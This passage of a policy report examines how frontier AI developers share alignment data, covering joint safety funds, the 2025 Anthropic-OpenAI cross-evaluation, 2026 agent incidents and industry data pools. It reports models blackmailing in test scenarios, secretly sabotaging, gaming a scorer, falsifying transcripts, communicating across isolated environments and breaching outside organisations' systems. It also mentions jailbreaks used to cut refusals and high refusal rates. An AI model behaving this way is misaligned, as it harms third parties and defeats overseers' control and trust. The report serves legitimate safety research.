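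The rule also excludes the records outsiders need most, which describe misbehaviour that a developer caught and fixed before release. Without them, a grantee cannot check whether the fix removed the behaviour or only trained the model to hide it.

The second round relaxed the rule only slightly. The calls on agents and cybersecurity still required projects to focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions", in the words of the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity *RFP* (2024). The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) left out those words and also allowed work on specialised biological design tools. But grantees can study an unreleased model only if a developer supplies one, and none of the three calls offered to arrange that.

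In their work on the bacterial benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues recommend testing both the deployed model and a version without guardrails, because the difference shows how much protection the guardrails give. They had no access to a version without guardrails, so they tested only a deployed model. They chose an open-source model, partly to save money, and used jailbreaks to make it refuse less often.

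This project does not prove what the other 22 grantees received. But it was one of the two benchmarks the Forum chose to publicise, and it covered a risk its members treat as a priority, so members would have had an obvious reason to lend it a model. There is no public sign that any member gave any grantee internal transcripts, checkpoints or models without safeguards.

Grantees can still produce useful alignment data under these conditions. A university group could run every member's released models on the same thousand tasks, each with tests that are easy to cheat, and publish the labelled transcripts. Academics would learn more about how models differ from those transcripts than from anything the Forum has released.

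Some of the fund's topics have been relevant to open-weight developers. The biosecurity call invited proposals on safeguards that survive when someone modifies an open-weight model, and on removing hazardous knowledge from a model's parameters. None of the 11 second-round project titles mentions either subject, though a project could still cover one.

### The novice laboratory study

In June 2025 the Forum also announced that it was funding a study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The study would measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform with an AI model than with other sources of information. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure in a laboratory at the second of four standard biosafety levels. One group would have a leading AI model that could handle images as well as text, and the other would have only the internet.

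A test like this can correct a misleading benchmark. A model might answer hundreds of troubleshooting questions correctly and still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or who handles the equipment badly. The test is also far more expensive than a set of questions, so it makes sense for several companies to fund one large study together.

The study is probably the 153-participant trial that Hong and others reported in 2026. The trial's design closely fits the Forum's description, but the Forum's announcement does not name the researchers or give the number of participants. The success rate was 5.2% with AI help and 6.6% with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with AI help and five without it, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It is unclear whether the participants' individual data were released.

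The Forum planned for an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review all the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This is better than leaving the decision to the companies, which might want to suppress results that made their models look dangerous. A similar board could decide which alignment transcripts are safe to release. The study's own data would describe people working in a laboratory with an AI model as their assistant, and would provide little evidence about whether the model itself was aligned.

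### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a larger joint fund focused on alignment, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution alone exceeds the AI Safety Fund's whole second round. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners, so four of the Forum's six members support the project.

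Most of the companies pay for alignment research elsewhere, so the AI Safety Fund's emphasis on misuse is hard to attribute to a general lack of interest in alignment. They may see the Forum as the place to address urgent threats such as biological weapons, and a government-run programme as better suited to longer-term work.

The institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 projects after expert review. Because a government body runs the competition, a company can pay for research without managing the grants, which avoids the Forum's current conflict of interest. The institute has its own interests too, but it doesn't sell frontier models.

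The institute describes three of the projects in detail. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system that is easier to inspect and less likely to pursue goals of its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. None of the three descriptions mentions a dataset of misbehaving models, though the other 57 projects may include one.

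The Alignment Project seems no better than the AI Safety Fund at providing access to data. Its announcement offers money for people, time, computing power and collaboration but does not mention developers' internal records. A developer could still help a particular grantee privately.

The two funds differ more in their publication terms. In April 2024 the AI Safety Fund promised to publish the outcomes of its research on its website. In the second round, reviewers scored proposals partly on openness, and applicants who wanted to limit access had to justify it. This is a sensible test, but a plan in an application is weaker than a contractual duty to release the data.

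By contrast, the Alignment Project's standard contract for grants from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lets the grantee own what it produces, including databases, and spend grant money on publishing its results. It also gives the department a permanent, free, worldwide licence to publish the material, or license it to others, in support of other projects. If a grantee built a collection of deceptive transcripts and left it on a private server, the department could pass it to other researchers.

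This is a stronger safeguard against useful data disappearing, but the contract does not require the grantee to publish, and the department may decide not to use its licence. Projects that OpenAI or another partner pays for may also have different terms.

The licence covers only material that the grantee produces. If a developer lent a grantee its reward-hacking logs, the department would need the developer's permission to publish them.

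## Case reports: the 2025 cross-evaluation and the 2026 agent incidents

Two developers can also exchange alignment findings without a consortium or a joint fund. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's models, and on 27 August both published the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

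Each company tested the other's released models through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. Each also relaxed some of its external filters because those filters would have blocked the tests. The testers therefore saw how the models themselves behaved, with fewer safeguards than customers get.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
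| Subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements of fact, scheming |
| Main methods | An AI auditor that held long simulated conversations, with another AI model as judge, plus hand-built scenarios | Fixed sets of prompts, plus 13 agent scenarios run 100 times each |

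### What the two companies found

Anthropic's testers found no egregiously misaligned model from either company. They judged o3 to be about as well aligned as their own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help simulated users do harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In a modified version of a fictional office scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

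OpenAI's testers found that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret. In tests of factual recall, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. In the scheming scenarios, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

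Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and their reasons would apply to any pooled dataset. In Anthropic's sabotage tests, for example, Claude models secretly completed harmful side tasks much more often than OpenAI's models. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to general competence with Anthropic's testing tools, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Anyone who merged the two companies' records would struggle to separate differences between the models from differences between the tests.

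The scoring was also unreliable in places. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had marked some polite redirections as failures. They could discover this only because they had the full responses, so companies that share only scores may also pass on grading errors.

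### What changed hands

The companies gave each other access to models and exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings. Neither report describes handing over a full set of prompts, transcripts or graders. The companies published scores, discussion and selected excerpts.

Even so, each company must have produced many records about its rival's models. OpenAI's scheming tests alone involved 1,300 runs per model, and Anthropic's auditor produced thousands of simulated interactions. These records could have served as alignment datasets covering both companies' models, but no outsider could load and analyse them.

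Access was also uneven. OpenAI's report quotes Opus 4's reasoning at length, but Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not use any test that depends on reading it. This matters most for scheming, where the reasoning can show whether a false statement was deliberate.

Outsiders may have gained more from Anthropic's own release of some of its test materials, including the sabotage tests and the blackmail scenarios, than from the joint exercise itself. Bowman and colleagues expect close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of their safety testing because it takes so much organising, and they think openly released materials can reach more people. That is a good argument for publishing tests, but tests don't replace a company's own records of misbehaviour.

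The exercise shows that rivals can exchange alignment findings when only two of them have to agree. If each company approves a release 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, two companies both approve 49% of the time, while all six approve only 12% of the time. A swap also discourages free riding, since each side can stop testing or withhold its results if the other does. But both companies chose released models, about which they had the least to hide.

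### The attempt to repeat it

Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms on using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, still hoped that joint safety testing would become regular practice.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding successor to the 2025 cross-evaluation. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, places the talks earlier in the year and says the proposal covered API access to commercial models but excluded unreleased ones.

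Accounts of the outcome differ. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that negotiations were still under way on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claimed that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan was writing for an investment site, and nobody else seems to have confirmed the claim, though it fits The Information's headline. Either way, there is no public sign of a second round.

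The draft terms are discouraging even if the deal survives. Both companies would promise not to retain the other's data from the tests. This would stop either company from training on the other's outputs, but under a strict reading, it would also require each company to delete the evidence for any conclusions it kept.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By then, developers had much more serious misbehaviour to share information about. During 2026, AI agents built by four of the Forum's six members reached outside organisations' systems in ways their developers had not intended, mostly during tests. The table draws mainly on Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first of Anthropic's faulty tests to April.

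| Developer and outside party | When it happened | First public disclosure | Logs or transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets | Attack began 11 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | Reports with excerpts; about 1,300 transcripts shown to outside investigators |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | None known |
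| OpenAI: US government websites | Unclear | OpenAI, 25 September | None known |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Written account; no full logs known |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Anthropic, 9 October | Written account; no full logs known |
| Anthropic: a software maintainer, during a UK government test | Summer | Anthropic, 23 October | Written account; no full logs known |
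| Meta: one company | Unclear | Meta, 5 August | None known |
| Google: three companies | May | Google, 18 September | None known |

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the UK's AI Security Institute had already disclosed, in early August, attacks by Anthropic and OpenAI models on real people and organisations during its tests. In the police website case, which was milder than the others, the model submitted a false tip about a murder, and the site marked it as spam.

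Hugging Face spotted the intrusion first but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare incident 98 days after it happened and complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Google confirmed its incidents at least 110 days after they happened, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Developers were slow to tell the public, but the delays don't show when each company first knew or whether it had told its rivals in private.

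No developer appears to have published a complete set of incident logs, though such logs are clearly useful as alignment data. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on both recorded and simulated incidents. Other companies could run the same test on their own monitors if they had the logs.

### Whether one company's warning could have helped another

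The security start-up Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models behaved in unintended ways. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. At least two developers therefore seem to have encountered the same fault, and Google may have been a third.

In principle, this is an ideal case for sharing. If Anthropic had noticed the fault in April and told the other members, Google might have avoided its incidents in May. The warning could have been a paragraph naming the contractor, the fault and the dates to check, with no transcripts and almost nothing about how anyone trains models.

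But a company can't share a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each case involved one run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that reviewed 20,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of finding nothing. A warning in late July would have come too late to prevent Google's incidents, but it could have prompted Google to search its old logs.

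OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for each other across separate test environments since May, and in early July they caused an outage on an internal system, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. The company fixed the immediate problem and continued training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical report described several missed warnings. Other developers might have recognised the pattern if they had seen OpenAI's records of these incidents, but OpenAI would first have had to think the records were worth sharing.

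Irregular was probably better placed than any developer to spot a fault in its own test environment and warn all its clients, but its contracts may have made such a warning difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. That contract may not be Irregular's, and it restricts publishing rather than privately warning another client, but a cautious contractor could easily treat the two alike. Developers could fix this with little effort by letting a shared contractor tell every client about faults in its own systems.

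Unlike a short alert, a full incident record could also help a company work out why an agent continued after recognising that it had left its assigned task. The SC Media opinion piece *Defend AI together, or fail alone* argues that investigators must be able to replay what the agent saw and did and how people responded. It recommends describing incidents in a common format and saving outside web pages, because they can change or vanish. Developers would have to start collecting most of this before an incident, so they could not build a good pool of data from only the records that survive afterwards.

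Legal risk also gives companies a reason to share less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the alleged number is roughly right, far more useful records exist than the public disclosures suggest. But a company facing such a suit will be more cautious about sending a rival anything that a court might later order the rival to produce.

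### The silence about the Forum

The public record shows no role for the Forum's private information-sharing channel in any of these cases. The Associated Press does not mention the Forum in its timeline, and no developer seems to have credited the channel with a warning.

This is weak evidence that members didn't use the channel. It exists for confidential messages, and a warning about a fault that others had not yet fixed would be worth keeping confidential. Anthropic could have told Meta and Google about the test environment before its public post without changing the record outsiders see. Such a warning would have required at most a slightly broad reading of the 2025 agreement, which covers weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety. The Forum could settle the question without exposing secrets by stating how many members received a private alert about each incident before it was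 made public.

### What METR and Redwood Research saw

OpenAI did share detailed records of the Hugging Face attack with outside investigators. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

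The investigators concluded from these records that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers to a benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. The difference matters for designing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that are trying to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

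After the investigators pointed out that their first sets of transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more comprehensive set. Members of a data pool would find it much harder to tell what a contributor had left out.

OpenAI controlled much of what the public could read. It chose the dates the investigators would cover and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

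The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. This admission is unusually candid, and it shows a real limit on their independence, though they stand by their conclusions.

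The investigation suggests that a large incident pool would be hard to use. Analysing less than a week of activity at one company cost $400,000, more than the average grant in the AI Safety Fund's first round. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Anyone who pools records of misaligned agents will need to check that the agents haven't tampered with them.

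Academics and open-weight developers got a detailed public report but no dataset. They can learn from the report's conclusions, but its 30 quotations are too few to train a monitor.

### One evaluator at several companies

An evaluator that works inside several companies could compare their records without any company showing them to a rival. This may already be starting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot forbid publication but can redact categories of information fixed in advance, such as user data and details of model architecture. Those terms look better than the ones OpenAI set in July, because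 the limits on what the company can remove were decided before anyone knows the findings.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that Apollo will see training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions, including for some unreleased models. This access is close to what Apollo would need to test the scheming monitors that the AI Safety Fund is paying it to build, and Apollo got it through a direct agreement with one developer.

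METR has published a list of questions that an incident investigation should answer, summarised by The Decoder. They include which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. If METR asked the same questions at both companies, it could show whether similar training leads to similar failures. That is one of the main questions researchers want pooled data to answer, and METR could address it without the transcripts leaving either company.

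But the companies may not allow the comparison. Reuters reports that they worry about embedded evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator from being embedded at one company while working at another. A narrower rule could apply to individual staff. Separate teams would work at each company, and a third team would compare only the findings both companies have cleared.

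## Comparison with data pools in other industries

US airlines already use an outside body to compare rivals' records, much as METR might for AI developers. Since 2007 they have sent flight data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE holds the data without the airlines' names and analyses it as a whole, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation as an industry AI developers could learn from.

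Four other schemes are useful comparisons. In the Cyber Threat Alliance, competing security firms exchange traces of cyberattacks, such as malicious files and internet addresses. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) keeps a database that helps online platforms recognise terrorist content. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, runs Lantern, which companies use to warn each other about accounts and links involved in child sexual exploitation. In MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict how molecules behave, without showing each other their data.

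| | ASIAS | Cyber Threat Alliance | GIFCT database | Lantern | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members pool | Flight data and safety reports | Traces of attacks, with context | Digital fingerprints of terrorist content | Suspect accounts, links and behaviour | Changes to a shared model |
| Who holds it | MITRE | The alliance, with a copy at each member | GIFCT | The Tech Coalition, on a platform run by Meta | Each company kept its own data |
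| What members must contribute | Data under a signed memorandum | A minimum amount of new information | Nothing fixed | Enough to meet engagement criteria | Training on their own data |
| Main legal protection | Limits on using the data for punishment | The 2015 cyber-sharing law | No special exemption | A contract between participants | A contract between participants |
| Latest size | Over 220 operators | Over 280 million items, during the pandemic | 408,000 items in 2024 | Over 2 million signals by the end of 2025 | 2.6 billion data points |
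| What outsiders see | Safety alerts and some studies | Published threat research | Totals and labelling rules | Yearly totals | Methods, code and average results |

### A neutral body to hold the records

ASIAS began with seven airlines, and more than 220 operators have now signed up, including operators of private aircraft and helicopters. Airlines mainly contribute automatic logs of details such as speed, height and control settings on routine flights, and voluntary reports that crews file when something goes wrong. ASIAS combines these with radar tracks, weather data and reports from air traffic controllers.

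A crew's report might describe a collision alarm during landing. The flight data would show how the aircraft moved, and the radar would show what was nearby. With enough such cases, analysts can tell whether the alarms cluster around a particular runway. At Denver, about ten years of work on the problem ended in 2022 with a slightly angled approach to one runway, which keeps landing aircraft further from those using the parallel runway. This kind of analysis helped lead to the change.

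Airlines agreed to all this in stages. From 2010 they could compare themselves with an anonymous industry average, but they agreed to combine their records flight by flight only in 2015, eight years after the programme began. A 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway depended on that decision. By comparison, the Forum's information-sharing agreement is still very young, at less than two years old in November 2026.

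The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, funds the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program and hired MITRE to run its data sharing and analysis. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), published by the National Business Aviation Association, describes MITRE as a trusted third party. MITRE doesn't compete with airlines, so an airline can send it embarrassing data without helping a competitor. The Forum is in a weaker position because its members fund it and sit on its board. It could hire a neutral organization to hold the data, but it would need to find the money, and no government agency has offered to pay for a pool of alignment data.

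Smaller operators gain the most from pooling, because many don't generate enough data to see their own risks. According to older figures in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, business and private operators had contributed data from about 17,000 flights, while airlines had contributed data from many millions.

The number of accidents ASIAS has prevented is hard to estimate. In autumn 2007, when ASIAS was only just starting, an industry safety team reported that commercial aviation's fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%, so the programme cannot explain that fall. There is better evidence that ASIAS led to specific safety measures. The same team adopted three in 2009 after ASIAS studied cockpit warnings of approaching terrain. In 2014 it adopted measures based entirely on ASIAS data for the first time, without waiting for an accident or incident. A pool of alignment data would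 be similarly valuable if it let developers fix a pattern of cheating before an agent did serious damage.

### What each member must put in

The Cyber Threat Alliance has the strictest contribution rule of the five. It is also the most similar to the Forum in legal form, as a 501(c)(6) organisation whose members compete with each other. Security firms formed it informally in 2014 and made it a non-profit in 2017.

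According to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017), the rule at first required each member to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An "observable" that nobody had submitted before, such as a malicious web address, earned five points. Each piece of context, such as the suspected attackers or the industry they were targeting, earned ten. A member could therefore meet the minimum with 2,000 new addresses without context, or with 286 new addresses with three pieces of context each.

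The scoring deals with some of the problems that economic theory predicts. A firm that contributes nothing can't use the full pool, and a firm earns no points for an observable that others have already sent. Neil Jenkins, then the alliance's chief analytic officer, said that the alliance tags each contribution with the sender's name, so firms have to stand by their data. He says in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that there are "no free rides". The ISAO Standards Organization, which lists information-sharing groups, also describes the minimum contribution as a condition of membership.

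The volume of sharing has grown. Jenkins reports more than 3.5 million observables a month. An alliance announcement from the pandemic years, Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*, gives 350,000 to 400,000 a day, roughly three times that rate. By then, members had also sent each other more than 675 reports ahead of publication, usually by one to three days. The alliance is still recruiting, and Ikusi (2026), which focuses on Mexico and Latin America, announced in September that it had joined.

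These figures measure activity, and they come from people who run or belong to the alliance. The alliance's response to the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 is better evidence of its value. Many defenders were searching for the emails they assumed had spread it. The alliance's members shared what they had seen and found that none of them had any such emails, so they could stop looking. No single firm could have been nearly as confident, because the emails might have gone to another firm's customers.

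A points system alone would not stop AI developers from meeting their minimum with uninformative records, such as thousands of similar cases of cheating on coding tests. It would have to give more points for new kinds of failure and complete records than for volume, and someone would have to judge what counts as new.

Lantern is less strict about contributions. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 31 companies took part in 2025 and 23 met its engagement criteria, nearly twice as many as the year before. Three of the 31 were financial institutions, which receive signals but do not send them, so at least five of the eight companies that fell short were technology companies. The consultancy BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the coalition commissioned when Lantern had ten participants, had already found that engagement varied significantly.

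Yet Lantern's participants shared nearly a million signals in 2025, so a pool can work even when some members do little. Lantern's task is easier than an alignment pool's would be, because a platform loses almost nothing when a competitor bans a child abuser, and the companies have to find these accounts anyway to protect their own users.

Lantern lets banks receive signals without contributing any, because they can act on signals about payments in ways that social media companies can't. This is a precedent for letting academics participate by labeling transcripts or testing monitors instead of contributing records.

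Strict participation rules can exclude smaller companies as well as free riders. BSR warned that some small companies might lack the staff to review every signal by hand or collect the figures Lantern requires, and recommended helping them. A small open-weight developer might also lack the staff to clean and label transcripts.

### Formats that computers can match

Pools grow much faster when a computer can use a contribution without anyone reading it. GIFCT's database stores hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. When one platform finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database with a label. Other platforms calculate hashes for their users' uploads and look for matches. Altering a single pixel completely changes some types of hash, but others stay similar when an image is cropped or compressed.

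The hash reveals almost nothing about the platform that contributed it. It also means the same thing to every platform, because hashing the same file by the same method produces the same code. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*, which seems to have the latest published total, counts 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

Cyber threat data is more complicated, but security firms have agreed on formats for it. The alliance uses STIX, a common language for describing an attack and its context, and the ATT&CK framework, a shared catalogue of attackers' methods. Each detail has a set place in a record, so members can use software to turn an incoming record into protection for customers within minutes.

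Lantern's signals are less uniform. A matching link is easy to check, but a report that someone keeps trying to move conversations with children to another app calls for judgement. Participants are therefore expected to review signals manually and confirm a breach of their own rules before they act. A transcript of a model cheating is closer to such a report than to a hash, and it can be hundreds of pages long.

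### Protection from punishment

An airline that reports its own mistakes gives its regulator evidence that could be used to punish it. FAA rules reduce this risk by barring the agency from punishing an airline or its staff based on data from approved flight-recording programmes, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. ASIAS members also promise to use each other's sensitive information only to improve safety.

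The Cyber Threat Alliance relies heavily on the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose antitrust exemption also covers sharing information about some AI jailbreaks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists other benefits that matter to legal departments worried about sharing. Companies can share information without losing the confidentiality of their communications with their lawyers, and the government has to protect the commercial secrets it receives.

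The Act also shows how fragile such protection can be. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed twice in the year before September 2026. Congress made its February renewal retroactive, but companies that shared data during the first lapse couldn't have known it would. Thirty-five business associations have since told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. If so, sharing should have fallen during the lapses, but there seem to be no public figures on whether it did.

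AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA's promise. If OpenAI put its incident logs into a pool, California could try to obtain them for its lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can itself require them to report to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, but complete immunity would go too far. The FAA's rule protects one set of data from one use, and the agency can still investigate an airline with evidence from elsewhere. A similar rule for AI could stop a regulator from using pooled transcripts to fine the company that contributed them, but still let it act on anything else it learned about the same incident.

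### What researchers and the public can see

GIFCT's database has attracted the strongest complaints about access. The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in a 2020 essay, *The Rise of Content Cartels*, that outsiders could not check what platforms put in the database. Human rights groups raised similar concerns that year. If a platform wrongly labels a journalist's war footage as terrorist propaganda, other platforms may remove it too, and evidence of war crimes may disappear from public view. Researchers can't estimate how often this happens without seeing the content and the labels.

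GIFCT has since published its labelling rules and broken down the database's contents by category. It also has an independent advisory committee and an academic network, which published 120 short analyses in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). These are improvements, but they don't answer the main complaint, because researchers can't use category totals to check whether a particular label is right. To do that, they would need samples of the original content, which the platforms hold. The hashes alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers normally can't recover a video from its hash.

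Anthropic was one of seven new members to join GIFCT in 2025. So at least one frontier developer is willing to join a scheme against misuse with members well outside the AI industry.

Lantern is even more closed. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025) says that companies must sign a formal legal agreement after a compliance review, and that the programme is not available to researchers, charities, police or governments. There are good reasons to keep names and accounts private, especially when a signal may be wrong. The coalition's rules require every participant to have an appeals process, which helps, but BSR pointed out that if several companies close a person's accounts because of the same unsubstantiated signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately.

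Lantern's published totals are also hard to interpret. Since the programme began, its signals have contributed to more than 350,000 actions against accounts, links and content. The 2025 total for these three categories was 76,928, so more than 270,000 actions must have come earlier, when fewer companies took part. Without more detailed data, an outsider can't tell whether the companies acted less often in 2025 or the coalition changed how it counts.

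ASIAS is somewhat more open. Universities can take part in some of its activities if they accept its rules, and the FAA publishes safety alerts based on its findings, so airlines outside the programme can learn from them. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general complained in 2013 that the FAA's own inspectors had limited access to ASIAS. In 2021 the same office found that the programme still needed to get better at predicting and communicating risks. ASIAS started introducing modernised tools in 2025, which may address some of these problems.

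None of these pools simply lets independent researchers download its members' records, so an alignment pool that copied them exactly would give academics nothing to analyse.

### Joint training without a common store

MELLODDY took a different approach because drug companies regard their chemical libraries as some of their most valuable secrets. The ten companies used federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners.

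1. Each company converted its molecules and laboratory results into the same numerical format.
2. Each company received an identical copy of the model's shared layers, which learn to describe a molecule in a useful way. It attached its own private final layers, which turn that description into predictions for its own laboratory tests.
3. Each company trained on a batch of its own data and calculated how the shared layers should change to make its predictions more accurate.
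4. Each company disguised its proposed change with random numbers and sent it to a central server. The random numbers cancelled out when the server added all ten changes together.
5. The server updated the shared layers and sent everyone the new version. The companies then repeated the last three steps many times.

In simplified form, the update in the final step is

new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀) / 10

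where w stands for the shared layers' parameters, g₁ to g₁₀ are the gradients the companies calculate (the direction in which each parameter would increase that company's error), and η sets how large a step to take.

For example, two companies whose true numbers are 4 and 2 could disguise them, as in step 4, by privately agreeing on a random number, 7. The first adds 7 and sends 11, and the second subtracts 7 and sends −5. The server adds these and gets 6, the correct total, without either company revealing its number.

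The companies jointly trained models on more than 2.6 billion data points covering over 21 million molecules. Each company then compared these models with one trained only on its own data. The project reported that joint training typically made models about 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and about 2% better at estimating how active they were. The models could also make confident predictions for a range of new molecules about 10% larger. Heyndrickx and colleagues, who published the detailed results in 2023, found larger gains in predicting drug safety and how the body processes a drug. They also found diminishing returns from adding more data.

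These are modest gains for a project that cost about €18.4 million over three years. Its average annual cost was more than twice the Forum's 2025 revenue. The gains might still be worth the money to companies that screen millions of molecules, but outsiders can't check them because each company tested the models on its own secret data.

AI developers could use the same method to train a monitor for reward hacking. Each developer would start with the same small language model, train it on its own labelled transcripts and exchange only the disguised changes to the model. A rival couldn't use the transcripts for distillation, because it would never receive them. If the members released the finished monitor, academics and open-weight developers could use it too.

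However, the result would be a model, not a dataset, so it would fail the first of the four tests for a shared alignment dataset. Researchers could use the monitor to find cheating but couldn't read the examples it had learned from. Secrecy would also make bad contributions harder to find. If one company labelled honest runs as cheating, the monitor would get worse and the others might not know why. Language models can also memorise text, so the monitor might leak parts of a confidential transcript. The members would have to test for this before releasing the monitor.

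### What five chosen examples cannot prove

All five schemes became large enough to publish results. Pools that failed early are much harder to find, and some of them may have had the same features. The information-sharing centres for cybersecurity also offered companies an outside body to report to, but few companies seem to have used it in the early years.

The successful pools don't all have the same features. ASIAS depends on a neutral holder, while MELLODDY had no common data store. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires minimum contributions, but GIFCT built a large database without them. Common formats are the most widely shared feature, though even Lantern's signals often need human judgement. These features probably help, but five cases are too few to show how much each one matters or whether a pool could succeed without it.

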